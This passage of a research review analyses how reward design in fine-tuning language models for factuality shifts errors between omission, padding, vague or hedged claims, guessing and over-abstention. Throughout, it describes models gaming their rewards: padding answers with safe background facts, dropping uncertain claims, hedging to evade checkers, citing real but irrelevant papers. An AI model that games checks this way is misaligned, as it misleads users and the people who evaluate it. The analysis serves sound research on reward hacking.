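Errors shifted at both ends of the range of relevance weights. With a relevance weight of 0.4, completeness fell from −0.053 to −0.231, so answers left out more than before training. With a weight of 0.2, relevance fell from 0.513 to 0.425, and answers contained more padding. Training penalized both error types in every run. Wu and colleagues also say that the higher relevance weight leads to more factual errors. It did compared with the other two weights, but factuality was still slightly better than before training.

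Only the middle weight avoided making any category worse. Wu and colleagues found it by trying many combinations of weights and choosing one that let all three rewards increase during training. This worked because they tracked each category separately, but it could only prevent errors from shifting into the categories they measured.

Wu and colleagues see these results as customization. Xie and colleagues extend the idea by merging trained models so that users can choose the balance without retraining.

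Whether customization is a better description than error shift depends on what the short answers leave out. A user who asks for brevity expects to lose background, but not part of the answer, such as one of the two prime ministers. The completeness score doesn't distinguish between these omissions. Annotators listed the passage sentences missing from the starting model's answers, and 31% of those sentences contained an answer to the question, while the rest contained background. Wu and colleagues don't give this breakdown for the trained models, though it would be the most useful number for deciding between the two descriptions.

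The paper prints one example, for the question of when the French joined the American Revolution on the colonists' side. The short answer mentions the secret supplies of 1775 and the alliance of 1778, and has a sentence about support from Spain and the Dutch Republic. It omits the date Britain declared war on France, which the longer answers include. That date is arguably more relevant to the question than Spanish and Dutch support, so at least in this case the shorter answer leaves out more than padding.

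### Training on overall preferences

Wu and colleagues also trained the starting model in the standard way, on people's choices between whole answers. The annotators considered all the errors they could find but didn't label them by type. On the test questions, factuality rose from 0.749 to 0.781 and completeness from −0.053 to 0.101, while relevance fell from 0.513 to 0.482.

The fall in relevance is small, but annotators confirmed it when they checked answers to 200 test questions. They found that the preference-trained model made far fewer factual errors than the starting model, but its answers were more irrelevant, repetitive and incoherent. For example, it added to its answer about Canada in 1920 that Meighen led the Conservative Party from 1920 to 1926 and from 1941 to 1942.

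So errors can shift even when nobody lists error types, because an overall preference still weights some errors more heavily than others. The annotators may have minded padding less than false claims, in which case the model learned what they wanted. Alternatively, the reward model may have failed to detect the padding, since it predicted the annotators' preferred answer only 57.2% of the time. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

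The same annotators found fewer errors of every type in answers from the model trained on all three error types than in those from the model trained on preferences. They rated the first model's answers better overall in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5% and equal in 45%. This modest advantage suggests that the extra padding didn't bother them much.

### How far to trust the scores

People did not systematically grade the outputs from the experiments that removed a reward or changed the reward weights. For the weight experiments, Wu and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen examples and found the expected pattern in 24. The other results come mainly from the same reward models that trained the policy. A policy can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, so its scores on the rewards it trained on may be too high. Scores for a removed reward are less likely to be inflated this way, because training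 never pushed the policy to raise them. The fall in relevance after the relevance reward was removed is therefore better evidence than the rise in completeness in the same run.

Wu and colleagues examined 20 of the relevance model's mistakes, and all of them concerned background information. The long answers were filled with copied background, so the model may have marked some useful text as irrelevant. The fall from 0.514 to 0.249 is too large to dismiss for this reason, but its exact size is uncertain.

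The annotation rules could also hide factual errors, because annotators did not check whether irrelevant text was false. Sentences with only a relevance error were therefore left out of the factuality model's training, and the human evaluation left similar text out of the factual error rate. If a policy replaced false statements that answer the question with false statements that don't, its measured factuality would improve. This matters most in the run without the relevance reward, where the relevance model rejected three-quarters of the text. Much of that text was copied from the passages, so it was probably accurate, but the factuality score of 0.771 isn't strong evidence that it was.

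More accurate reward models might not solve these problems. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) tested T5 models of three sizes on QA-Feedback with reward models of varying accuracy, and found that the most accurate reward models didn't always produce the best policies. It scored the policies with separate, highly accurate reward models, which is a sensible precaution, but these were trained on the same kind of annotations.

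### Similar experiments with newer models

T5-large is small and old, and errors might shift less in a stronger model that can already give full, correct answers. Two experiments from 2026 removed parts of the reward in newer training set-ups, with different results.

*RSAT* (2026) trained models to answer questions about tables and cite the cells that support each step. The reward favored both faithfulness to the cited cells and parsimony, which means citing only a few cells. Without the faithfulness reward, faithfulness fell from 0.977 to 0.117 for Qwen 7B and from 0.972 to 0.031 for Llama 8B. Without the parsimony reward, the parsimony score fell by about 40%, and the models cited five or six cells per step instead of one or two.

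These effects are large, but they come from comparing one trained model with another. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained only on demonstrations cited 15 cells in a single step. Citing too many cells may therefore be an existing fault that the parsimony reward removed, rather than one caused by training without that reward.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that removing a relevance reward had almost no effect. Such a reward is included because one based only on factuality can favour a detailed, true answer to some other question, as *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out. The 2026 paper trained a model with a method called FactGRPO, first without the relevance reward and then with it, on the same data and with the same training budget. The scores for long answers differed by less than two points out of 100, both before and after filtering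 for relevance.

This differs sharply from the T5-large result, where removing the relevance reward nearly doubled answer length. Training lasted only 400 steps, so a difference might still have appeared later. But the result also fits the covariance condition from the previous section, under which leaving irrelevance off the list makes it more common only if irrelevant answers tend to earn a higher reward. T5-large could earn factuality reward for each sentence it copied from the passages. If irrelevant answers brought no comparable gain under FactGRPO, there would have been little irrelevance for its relevance reward to prevent.

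## Factual precision as the reward: shorter or less relevant answers

The factuality reward in Wu and colleagues' experiment compared each sentence with Wikipedia passages that came with the question. Most questions to a chatbot come without passages, so a factuality reward for them needs a program that finds its own evidence. VeriScore is one such program, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses a GPT-5-based version of it as its main measure.

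### How VeriScore scores an answer

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, describe three steps:

1. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence and lists its verifiable claims. Each claim describes one event or state, with the details needed to identify it. Advice, opinions and fiction yield no claims.
2. The program submits each claim to Google Search and collects the titles and snippets of up to ten results.
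3. A language model decides whether the results support every part of the claim. If they don't, the claim counts as unsupported.

Factual precision is $F/T$, where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. If the sample answer about the Eiffel Tower had added that the view from the top is wonderful, its precision would still be 2/3, because an opinion isn't verifiable and so doesn't count toward $T$.

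An unsupported claim may still be true. When annotators labelled 320 claims by hand, the search results supported 176, contradicted 9, and did neither for the other 135. Song and colleagues found that the supported claims read like an encyclopedia, while the unsupported ones often connected two things that no search result mentioned together. One example was the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. A reward based on such labels will therefore penalize some true explanations, and a model could increase its reward by sticking to encyclopedic statements.

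As a measure for comparing models, VeriScore doesn't use precision alone. It combines precision with a form of recall:

$$F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R},\qquad P=\frac{F}{T},\qquad R=\min\!\left(\frac{F}{K},1\right)$$

$K$ is the median number of claims per answer across all the models compared. It was 32 for LongFact, a set of questions that call for answers several paragraphs long.

| Supported claims | Precision | Recall | Combined score |
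|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 45 of 50 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The combined score discourages very short answers, but Song and colleagues concede that it favours long ones. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote about 16 sentences per answer and averaged 56.0, while a later version wrote about 9 and averaged 43.5, a drop they attribute to the shorter answers. The score's recall component also counts any supported claim, whether or not the reader needed it.

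### Dropping doubtful claims and adding safe ones

When precision alone is the reward, adding a claim with probability $p$ of being supported to an answer with $F$ supported claims out of $T$ changes the expected precision from $F/T$ to $(F+p)/(T+1)$, which is an increase only if $p>F/T$. The threshold is therefore the answer's current precision, whereas under Wu and colleagues' reward it was one half. As an answer becomes more accurate, a further claim needs a higher probability of being supported to raise the reward.

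Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, 8 of them with a 95% chance of being supported and 12 with a 60% chance. There are two easy ways to raise its precision:

| Change | Expected supported claims | Expected unsupported claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | 5.2 | 0.74 |
| Drop the 12 doubtful claims | 7.6 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| Add 20 background facts, each 99% certain | 34.6 | 5.4 | 0.87 |

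Dropping claims leaves the reader with about seven fewer true ones. Adding background facts leaves every original error in place and makes the answer longer and less relevant. The same reasoning applies to other scores that check only what an output contains. An image description that names fewer objects is less likely to name one that isn't there, and a summary that copies whole sentences from its source is unlikely to contradict it.

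A model can't learn the missing facts instead, or at least not from a few hundred examples. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, trained a small model to prefer more accurate biographies that another copy of the model had written with a search tool. After training, false claims per biography rose from 23.7 to 34.9, and correct ones fell from 13.5 to 12.7. Lin and colleagues suspect that training on unfamiliar facts encourages a model to state things it doesn't know.

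Developers therefore usually select among the model's own answers. This can make correct answers more frequent, but it can also reward omission and padding.

### Preference pairs built from precision scores

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had a model write several answers to each question and scored each answer for accuracy. They paired the answers and treated the more accurate one in each pair as preferred. They then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other.

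They tried two ways of scoring. One was FActScore, the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. The other, which needed no reference text, turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and used the share of answers that matched the most common one as a sign of how likely the claim was to be true. The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer.

| Model and task | Before DPO | After, FActScore pairs | After, confidence pairs |
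|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.8 correct, 12.2 incorrect | 14.8 and 3.8 | 10.6 and 2.9 |
| Llama-1, medical questions | 10.8 and 6.3 | 10.9 and 4.5 | 12.3 and 6.9 |
| Llama-2, biographies | 12.2 and 5.2 | 17.1 and 2.0 | 11.3 and 2.1 |
| Llama-2, medical questions | 11.8 and 6.8 | 12.5 and 3.5 | 11.4 and 4.8 |

With FActScore pairs, incorrect claims fell in all four cases with no drop in correct claims, although the score didn't measure how much information an answer contained. With confidence pairs, correct claims fell in three cases, but the drop was large (23%) only for the Llama-1 biographies. Off-topic facts can't explain the medical results, because Tian and colleagues counted a medical claim as correct only if GPT-3.5 also judged it relevant.

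Some unmeasured qualities did change. Tian and colleagues noticed that trained models sometimes listed accurate biographical facts out of chronological order, and GPT-4 rated most of the answers it compared as less conversational than before. Human checkers confirmed that Llama-1 became more accurate when trained on FActScore pairs, improving from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions. They counted only total and incorrect facts, so their results would not have reflected a badly ordered biography.

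Lin and colleagues then moved from single tasks to general instructions with the much larger Llama-2 70B. One of their runs used only accuracy pairs.

| Questions | Average length | Correct claims | Incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 1,221 → 1,166 | 21.1 → 19.8 | 26.8 → 23.9 |
| Alpaca Fact (factual user requests) | 969 → 1,192 | 16.7 → 17.5 | 29.0 → 19.0 |
| FAVA (requests that need factual knowledge) | 912 → 1,104 | 21.2 → 20.0 | 25.8 → 15.9 |

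Only the biographies became shorter. On the other two sets, answers grew by more than a fifth while the total number of claims fell by a fifth or more, so claims per unit of length dropped by over a third. Claim counts can't distinguish useful explanation from padding, so the extra text may have been either.

Lin and colleagues conclude that training for accuracy alone may come at the expense of following instructions. In pairwise comparisons, though, their accuracy-trained model followed instructions better than the model before DPO, but not as well as a model trained on instruction-following pairs. It won 40.8% of comparisons against the instruction-trained model, while the starting model won 27.1%.

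The shift was clearer in the other direction, as training only for instruction following raised the number of incorrect claims on all three sets, from 26.8 to 35.0 on biographies. Answers also contained more correct claims, so the share of correct claims fell only slightly on two sets and rose on Alpaca Fact. Combining both kinds of pairs gave a win rate of 51.7%, but biographies still had 30.3 incorrect claims, more than before DPO.

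### Adding detail and relevance to the reward

DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. In online reinforcement learning, the reward program scores new answers as the policy changes, so the policy has more opportunity to find whatever the score overlooks. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a Meta paper revised in July 2026, applied online reinforcement learning to long answers. VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, too slow for such training, but running its steps in parallel cut the time to under five seconds.

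The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the researchers trained to reason before answering. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. Any other answer gets

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,B$$

The first term is a smoothed version of precision, and the 1 in the denominator avoids dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims. The second rewards detail, with each further supported claim adding less than the one before. In the third, $B$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The judge is the original model, which first writes its own answer and then picks the better of the two. The paper calls this term relevance, but the judge compares overall quality without a rubric, so the term covers more than relevance.

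With natural logarithms and leaving out the third term, the reward for three answers is:

| Supported claims | Plain precision | $F/(T+1)$ | With detail, $\lambda=0.01$ | With detail, $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1.15 |
| 45 of 50 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.27 |

The smoothing alone is enough to discourage one-fact answers, but it still ranks an answer with 10 correct facts out of 10 above one with 45 out of 50. The heavy detail weight reverses that order, but the light one does not.

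Early in the project, the researchers asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that specific details about his work weren't readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on both precision and detail, though it contained almost nothing about Wildes. The remark about unavailable details didn't lower the score because it wasn't a factual claim about the world that a search could confirm.

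### What each term changed

The table gives averages over six sets of questions. For the win rate, GPT-4o compared each answer with one from the original model.

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
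| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, heavy detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone more than halved the unsupported claims, but the judge preferred the original model's answers more often than not. Adding the detail term increased both precision and the number of supported claims but lowered the win rate to 36.9%. The researchers examined these answers and found true but general statements that had little to do with the question. This is the second route in the worked example above, in which safe background facts raise the average.

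Replacing the detail term with the relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4%. Compared with rewarding precision alone, this lowered precision by only 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by only one per answer.

The last row shows that another term can easily undo this protection. Going from 30 to 45 supported claims adds about 0.004 to the reward at the light detail weight and 0.039 at the heavy one, while winning the comparison adds 0.1. Adding the 15 claims therefore raises the expected reward only if it lowers the chance of winning by less than about 4 percentage points at the light weight, or about 39 at the heavy one.

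The relevance term also doesn't rule out an answer like the one about Wildes. An off-topic answer with 39 of 40 claims supported gets 39/41, or 0.95, from the precision term. An answer about Wildes with 8 of 12 supported gets 8/13 plus 0.1 for winning, or 0.72. The relevance term can change which answer scores higher only when their precision is fairly close. It presumably worked because the training method compares a few answers to the same question, and those rarely differ so much in precision.

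A win rate also reflects qualities other than relevance. GPT-4o may have marked some answers down for their tone or layout, and it probably gave little credit for greater accuracy, because language models are poor at checking facts in long texts. The explanation that relevance suffered comes from the researchers' reading of the answers.

### Where the shorter answers went

The paper warns that rewarding precision leads to much shorter and less detailed answers, but its own precision-only run doesn't show this. Supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, and the total number of claims fell from about 46 to 40 only because there were far fewer unsupported ones. The measured loss in that run was in the win rate.

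The loss of detail appears in an earlier stage of training, before any reinforcement learning, when the researchers had the model write ten answers to each question and trained it to imitate the most precise one. Average precision rose from 45.0 to 55.9, but supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Picking the most precise of ten answers favours brief ones, much as in the worked example. This stage also taught the model to reason before answering, which could have contributed. The main online run started from the resulting model, so the later growth in detail partly recovered what this stage had lost.

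The simplest explanation for why online training on precision added claims is that the model had plenty of facts to add that it was likely to get right. When precision is 56%, adding any claim with a more than 56% chance of being correct raises the expected precision.

The smoothed formula may have helped too, although this is an inference from the mathematics and none of the reported runs tests it. If every claim has the same chance $p$ of being supported, plain precision has an expected value of $p$ at any length, while the smoothed version gives

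$$p\,\frac{T}{T+1}$$

which rises with every added claim. Going from 1 claim to 10 raises this by 82%, but going from 30 to 40 raises it by less than 1%. So the smoothing can explain why answers didn't collapse to a single safe fact, but it is a weaker explanation for growth in answers that already had 30 claims.

In an answer with 30 of 40 claims supported, one more average claim still earns nearly twice as much from the smoothing as from the light detail term ($\lambda=0.01$). Either incentives this small do affect training, or some of the difference between the precision-only run and the run with added detail is due to chance. The table can't settle which, because it gives one figure for each setting and no margin of error. A run with plain $F/T$ would help.

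The paper's offline experiment tested a different safeguard. Each DPO pair contained answers that differed in precision by more than 10 percentage points but in length by no more than 10%, so that the model couldn't learn to prefer short answers. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, this holds an omitted attribute constant. The safeguard worked for length. Precision ended 22.8 points above the original model's, and supported claims averaged 25.7, slightly more than before training. But it didn't protect general quality, and the win rate fell to 37.8%, well below that of the precision-only online run.

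### Automatic scores without human checks

No humans checked these results. The paper acknowledges this and cites an estimate that verifying one long answer by hand costs $4. The final evaluation did use different models from training: VeriScore ran on another language model instead of the one behind the faster version used in training, and GPT-4o replaced the 8-billion-parameter judge used in the reward. These changes make it less likely that the policy merely learned the quirks of one model. They don't help with weaknesses that both versions of VeriScore share, such as marking a true explanation as unsupported because no snippet states it.

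The results behind the averages also differ widely between datasets. In the recommended run, with precision and relevance rewards, supported claims hardly changed on LongFact (36.8 to 37.2) or FAVA (30.7 to 30.8). On FACTORY, a set of especially hard questions, they rose from 7.8 to 20.2, but the win rate was only 47.1%. The average win rate of 54.4% is high largely because of LongFact, where it was 65.2%.

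The paper prints one pair of answers, to a question about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The original model gave many precise details, including numbers of beds and annual visits, and a good number of them were false. The trained model dropped most of these details and wrote more general sentences, such as that the hospital had adapted to the needs of the city over the years. It also gave both the founding date and the address twice. The original answer repeated itself too, so in this example repetition was an existing fault rather than one that replaced the false details.

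### Rewarding recall

A count of supported claims doesn't measure whether an answer contains the important ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, use a reward that comes closer to measuring this. Before training, they had the base model answer each question and extracted the claims from its answers. They then made a checklist for each question from the claims that Wikipedia supported, leaving out duplicates and unimportant facts.

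During training, a judge marks each fact on the checklist as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. If 8 of 20 facts are consistent, 2 are contradicted and 10 are missing, recall is 8/20, or 0.4. A second term, precision on the checklist, ignores missing facts, so it is 8/10. A third term, truthfulness, covers every claim in the answer, whether or not it is on the checklist. A separate trained model estimates the probability that each claim is true, and truthfulness is the average of these probabilities.

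Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with different weights on the three terms. Recall in the table follows VeriScore's definition, which compares the number of supported claims with a fixed target. Win rates are against the base model.

| Reward | LongWiki recall, precision | LongFact recall, precision | LongFact win rate | FACTORY recall, precision | FACTORY win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
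| Base model | 0.661, 0.435 | 0.614, 0.685 | – | 0.239, 0.314 | – |
| Truthfulness only | 0.369, 0.724 | 0.633, 0.793 | 36.8% | 0.243, 0.492 | 15.3% |
| Truthfulness and checklist precision | 0.434, 0.679 | 0.642, 0.761 | 49.2% | 0.241, 0.435 | 22.9% |
| Checklist recall and precision | 0.678, 0.424 | 0.729, 0.672 | 95.0% | 0.243, 0.266 | 81.5% |
| All three | 0.681, 0.552 | 0.776, 0.704 | 94.6% | 0.296, 0.350 | 65.5% |

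On LongWiki, the truthfulness reward clearly shifted errors, raising precision by 29 points and lowering recall by 29. Li and colleagues say that this reward severely reduces recall in general, but compared with the base model, it did so only on LongWiki. On the other two datasets, recall barely changed and win rates fell instead. The precision-only run in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* also produced more true claims and fewer wins.

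Another of their runs used FActScore as its factual reward and started from a model that could already reason. Recall fell from 0.503 to 0.472 on LongWiki and barely changed on the other two sets, but the model won only about 30% of comparisons with its starting point. Two research groups have thus found that counting supported claims can miss most of the harm from a precision reward.

Rewarding only the checklist terms, without truthfulness, produced the opposite shift, with precision ending a little below its starting level on all three sets, most clearly on FACTORY. Combining all three terms, with half the weight on truthfulness, kept both recall and precision above the base model's on every set.

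This supports adding a missing category to the reward, with some reservations. Every run of this kind already included a small reward for general quality from a separate preference model, yet win rates under the truthfulness reward were still poor. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a quality reward based on comparison with the original model did prevent poor win rates. The two quality rewards differ in scale and design, so it isn't clear why only the second worked, but just including a quality reward is evidently not enough.

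The checklist contains only facts that the base model produced when the researchers sampled it, so an answer can omit any other fact without losing reward. Lin and colleagues also note that rewards based on general preferences often favour longer and more detailed answers. A judge may share that tendency, so the win rates above 90% should be treated with caution.

### Real citations to the wrong papers

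References are easier to check than most claims, since a cited paper either exists or doesn't. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a student project at Stanford, used this as a reward for answers to medical questions. A program looks up every reference in two scholarly databases. With $N$ references, the reward is

$$R=\frac{N_{\text{valid}}-2N_{\text{invalid}}}{N}-0.1\,u$$

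where $u$ is the share of sentences without a citation. After training, the share of invented references fell from 85.5% to 76.7%. Over 160 answers, the number of verified references rose from 168 to 287, while the number of references per answer hardly changed. On one niche question, however, the trained model cited famous papers about something else. Goyal attributes this to a reward for existence that ignores relevance. It is a single example, so it doesn't indicate how common the problem was.

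An answer with no references gets a fixed reward of −1, which Goyal included to stop the model from avoiding penalties by citing nothing. The trained model's best average reward was −1.31, so citing nothing would have earned more. The model kept citing about as much as before, probably because it almost never left out references to begin with.

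## Penalties for wrong answers: abstention, hedging and vagueness

Under Goyal's reward, a response with no references scored −1. Any reward for accuracy also has to assign a score to giving no answer, and that score determines how confident a model must be before answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

### The confidence threshold

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule that makes the price explicit. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns, on average,

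$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

so answering beats abstaining only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t=0.5$, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.2. With $t=0.9$, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and the same answer loses 3.

Any reward with these three outcomes sets a threshold, even if its designers never chose one. If a correct answer earns $c$, an abstention $a$ and a wrong answer $w$, answering pays when

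$$p>\frac{a-w}{c-w}$$

Researchers have trained models at thresholds across the whole range. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared a reward that treats abstention as an error with one that scores it separately. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, gave 2 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025) gave 0.1 for a refusal in its reward for short answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, gave abstention the full reward.

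| Reward | Correct | Abstention | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benchmark grading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Wei and colleagues, abstention as error | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| Wei and colleagues, abstention separate | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Kang and colleagues | 2 | 0 | −3 | 60% |
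| Kalai and colleagues, $t=0.9$ | 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0 | never |

A fixed penalty gives only one threshold, so a developer who wants a different balance has to train another model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) addresses this limitation. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in each question, so that a single model can adjust to different thresholds.

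### Vague claims and hedged claims

A model can also raise its chance of being right by claiming less. Suppose "in 1907" has a 60% chance of being right and "early in the century" has a 95% chance. If both earn 1 point when right, their average scores depend on the penalty like this:

| Claim | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in 1907" | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| "early in the century" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
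| No claim | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The vague claim scores higher in every column, even without a penalty. The gap exists because a correct vague claim earns as much as a correct specific one, and heavier penalties widen it. With a penalty of 1, giving the exact year would score higher only if a correct year earned more than about 2.2 points.

Short factual questions usually leave less room for vagueness. A question that asks for a year has a reference answer, and a strict grader would mark "early in the century" wrong. Long answers seldom have a reference for each detail, so vague details are more likely to go unpenalized.

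Hedging can work in a similar way. The VeriScore program by Song and colleagues might extract nothing from "it may have opened in 1907", or it might drop the "may have" and check the rest. If it extracts nothing, the writer risks nothing by including the sentence. In the earlier example of an answer with 8 safe claims and 12 doubtful ones, hedging the 12 would then raise precision from 0.74 to 0.95, as deleting them would.

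VeriScore's combined score does rule out the extreme case, because the formula in *Only Say What You Know* gives 0 to an answer with no supported claims. The checker in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* is more lenient. It passes an answer if every sentence either has support or needs none. Its instructions exempt sentences such as opinions, questions and disclaimers, so an answer made up entirely of disclaimers would pass the factual check.

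### When abstention scores no better than an error

Kalai and colleagues are mainly concerned with the opposite problem, that benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could still score an abstention below a fair answer that contained false claims.

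Such grading favours confident, specific guesses. In three attempts, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, although it was told to give a date only if it knew it. Giving models a search tool doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search doesn't settle the question.

That argument is theoretical, but Wei and colleagues measured the effect. They trained two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents. Each cell below gives the average percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order.

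| Model | Before training | Abstention as error | Abstention scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no documents | 22.7, 61.4, 15.9 | 28.6, 70.6, 0.8 | 18.6, 12.9, 68.5 |
| Llama, no documents | 32.1, 53.1, 14.8 | 36.7, 63.3, 0 | 31.0, 20.5, 48.5 |
| Qwen, documents | 38.6, 46.5, 14.9 | 47.9, 50.1, 2.0 | 37.6, 14.6, 47.8 |
| Llama, documents | 37.7, 54.1, 8.2 | 52.2, 47.7, 0.1 | 44.4, 18.8, 36.8 |

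When abstention counted as an error, it almost disappeared, and wrong answers rose above their starting level in three of the four cases. Correct answers rose in all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen an improvement every time. For Llama without documents, abstention fell by 14.8 points, while correct answers rose by 4.6 points and wrong answers by 10.2.

### Scoring abstention separately

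Scoring abstentions as 0 instead of −1 reversed this. Wrong answers fell by 32 to 49 points, while correct answers fell by 1 to 4 points in three cases and rose by nearly 7 in the fourth.

The training method, GRPO, helps explain why abstention didn't spread to every question. It samples several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If half the answers are wrong and half abstain, the average is −0.5, so training makes abstention more likely. If half are correct and half abstain, the average is 0.5, so training makes abstention less likely. Wei and colleagues observed both trends during training.

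They also tried other rewards for abstention. These figures are for Llama on CRAG with documents, and those for correct answers can be calculated from the other reported numbers.

| Reward for abstention | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
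| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Going from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct answers by 1.1 points. Going from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by only 3.6 points and correct answers by 6.1 points. Even so, the most cautious model answered more questions correctly than the model before training.

Wei and colleagues conclude that an abstention reward of 0 gives the best balance. But their main measure subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, which is equivalent to averaging that same reward. If an abstention is worth half a point to users, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores higher, about 52 to 49. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that changing the abstention reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

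Wrong answers can fall without a large rise in abstentions. On CRAG questions that ask the model to choose between two named things, correct answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9%, while abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%. The method also did not reduce accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, where correct answers went from 83.0% to 84.6%. All of these questions have short answers, so the results give little evidence about how the method affects the level of detail in answers.

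### Full marks for not being contradicted

Chen and colleagues used the same reward, Binary RAR, for short and long answers. A judge model checks the whole answer against retrieved documents. The reward is 0 if any part of the answer contradicts the documents and 1 otherwise, so an abstention gets 1.

Under this rule, if claims are right or wrong independently and the judge catches every false one, an answer's chance of being rewarded is the product of its claims' probabilities of being true. The answer with 8 claims at 95% and 12 at 60% has only a 0.14% chance. Dropping the 12 doubtful claims raises that to 66%, but then adding 20 background facts at 99% each would lower it to 54%. Adding claims therefore never raises the expected reward, and removing any claim that isn't certain always does.

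Only the KL penalty opposes this pull towards abstention. Correct answers and abstentions earn the same reward, so the ratio between them should stay the same as in the starting model, and abstention should grow mainly on questions that the starting model usually got wrong. For example, if the starting model abstains on a question 10% of the time and training eliminates its wrong answers, abstention rises to only 11% if the model was originally wrong 10% of the time, but to 67% if it was wrong 85% of the time.

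The results for Qwen3-8B fit this account. PopQA contains short factual questions, and GPQA contains hard multiple-choice questions. Some of the percentages below are calculated from the reported error rates and the accuracy on attempted questions.

| Questions | | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Before | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| PopQA | After | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
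| GPQA | Before | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA | After | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost everything the model dropped was false. Its average score on ten benchmarks of other skills rose from 61.6 to 62.2. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to everyday requests, fell from 54.7 to 53.9, whereas training on VeriScore lowered it to 42.2. Chen and colleagues stopped a run if any of the ten benchmark scores fell by more than 10%, which accounts for some of the stability.

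Their test of weaker and stronger KL penalties confirms that the strength of the penalty matters. With a coefficient of 0.001, the model earned its reward by giving very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell. With 0.003, the answers stayed informative.

### Long answers that lose detail

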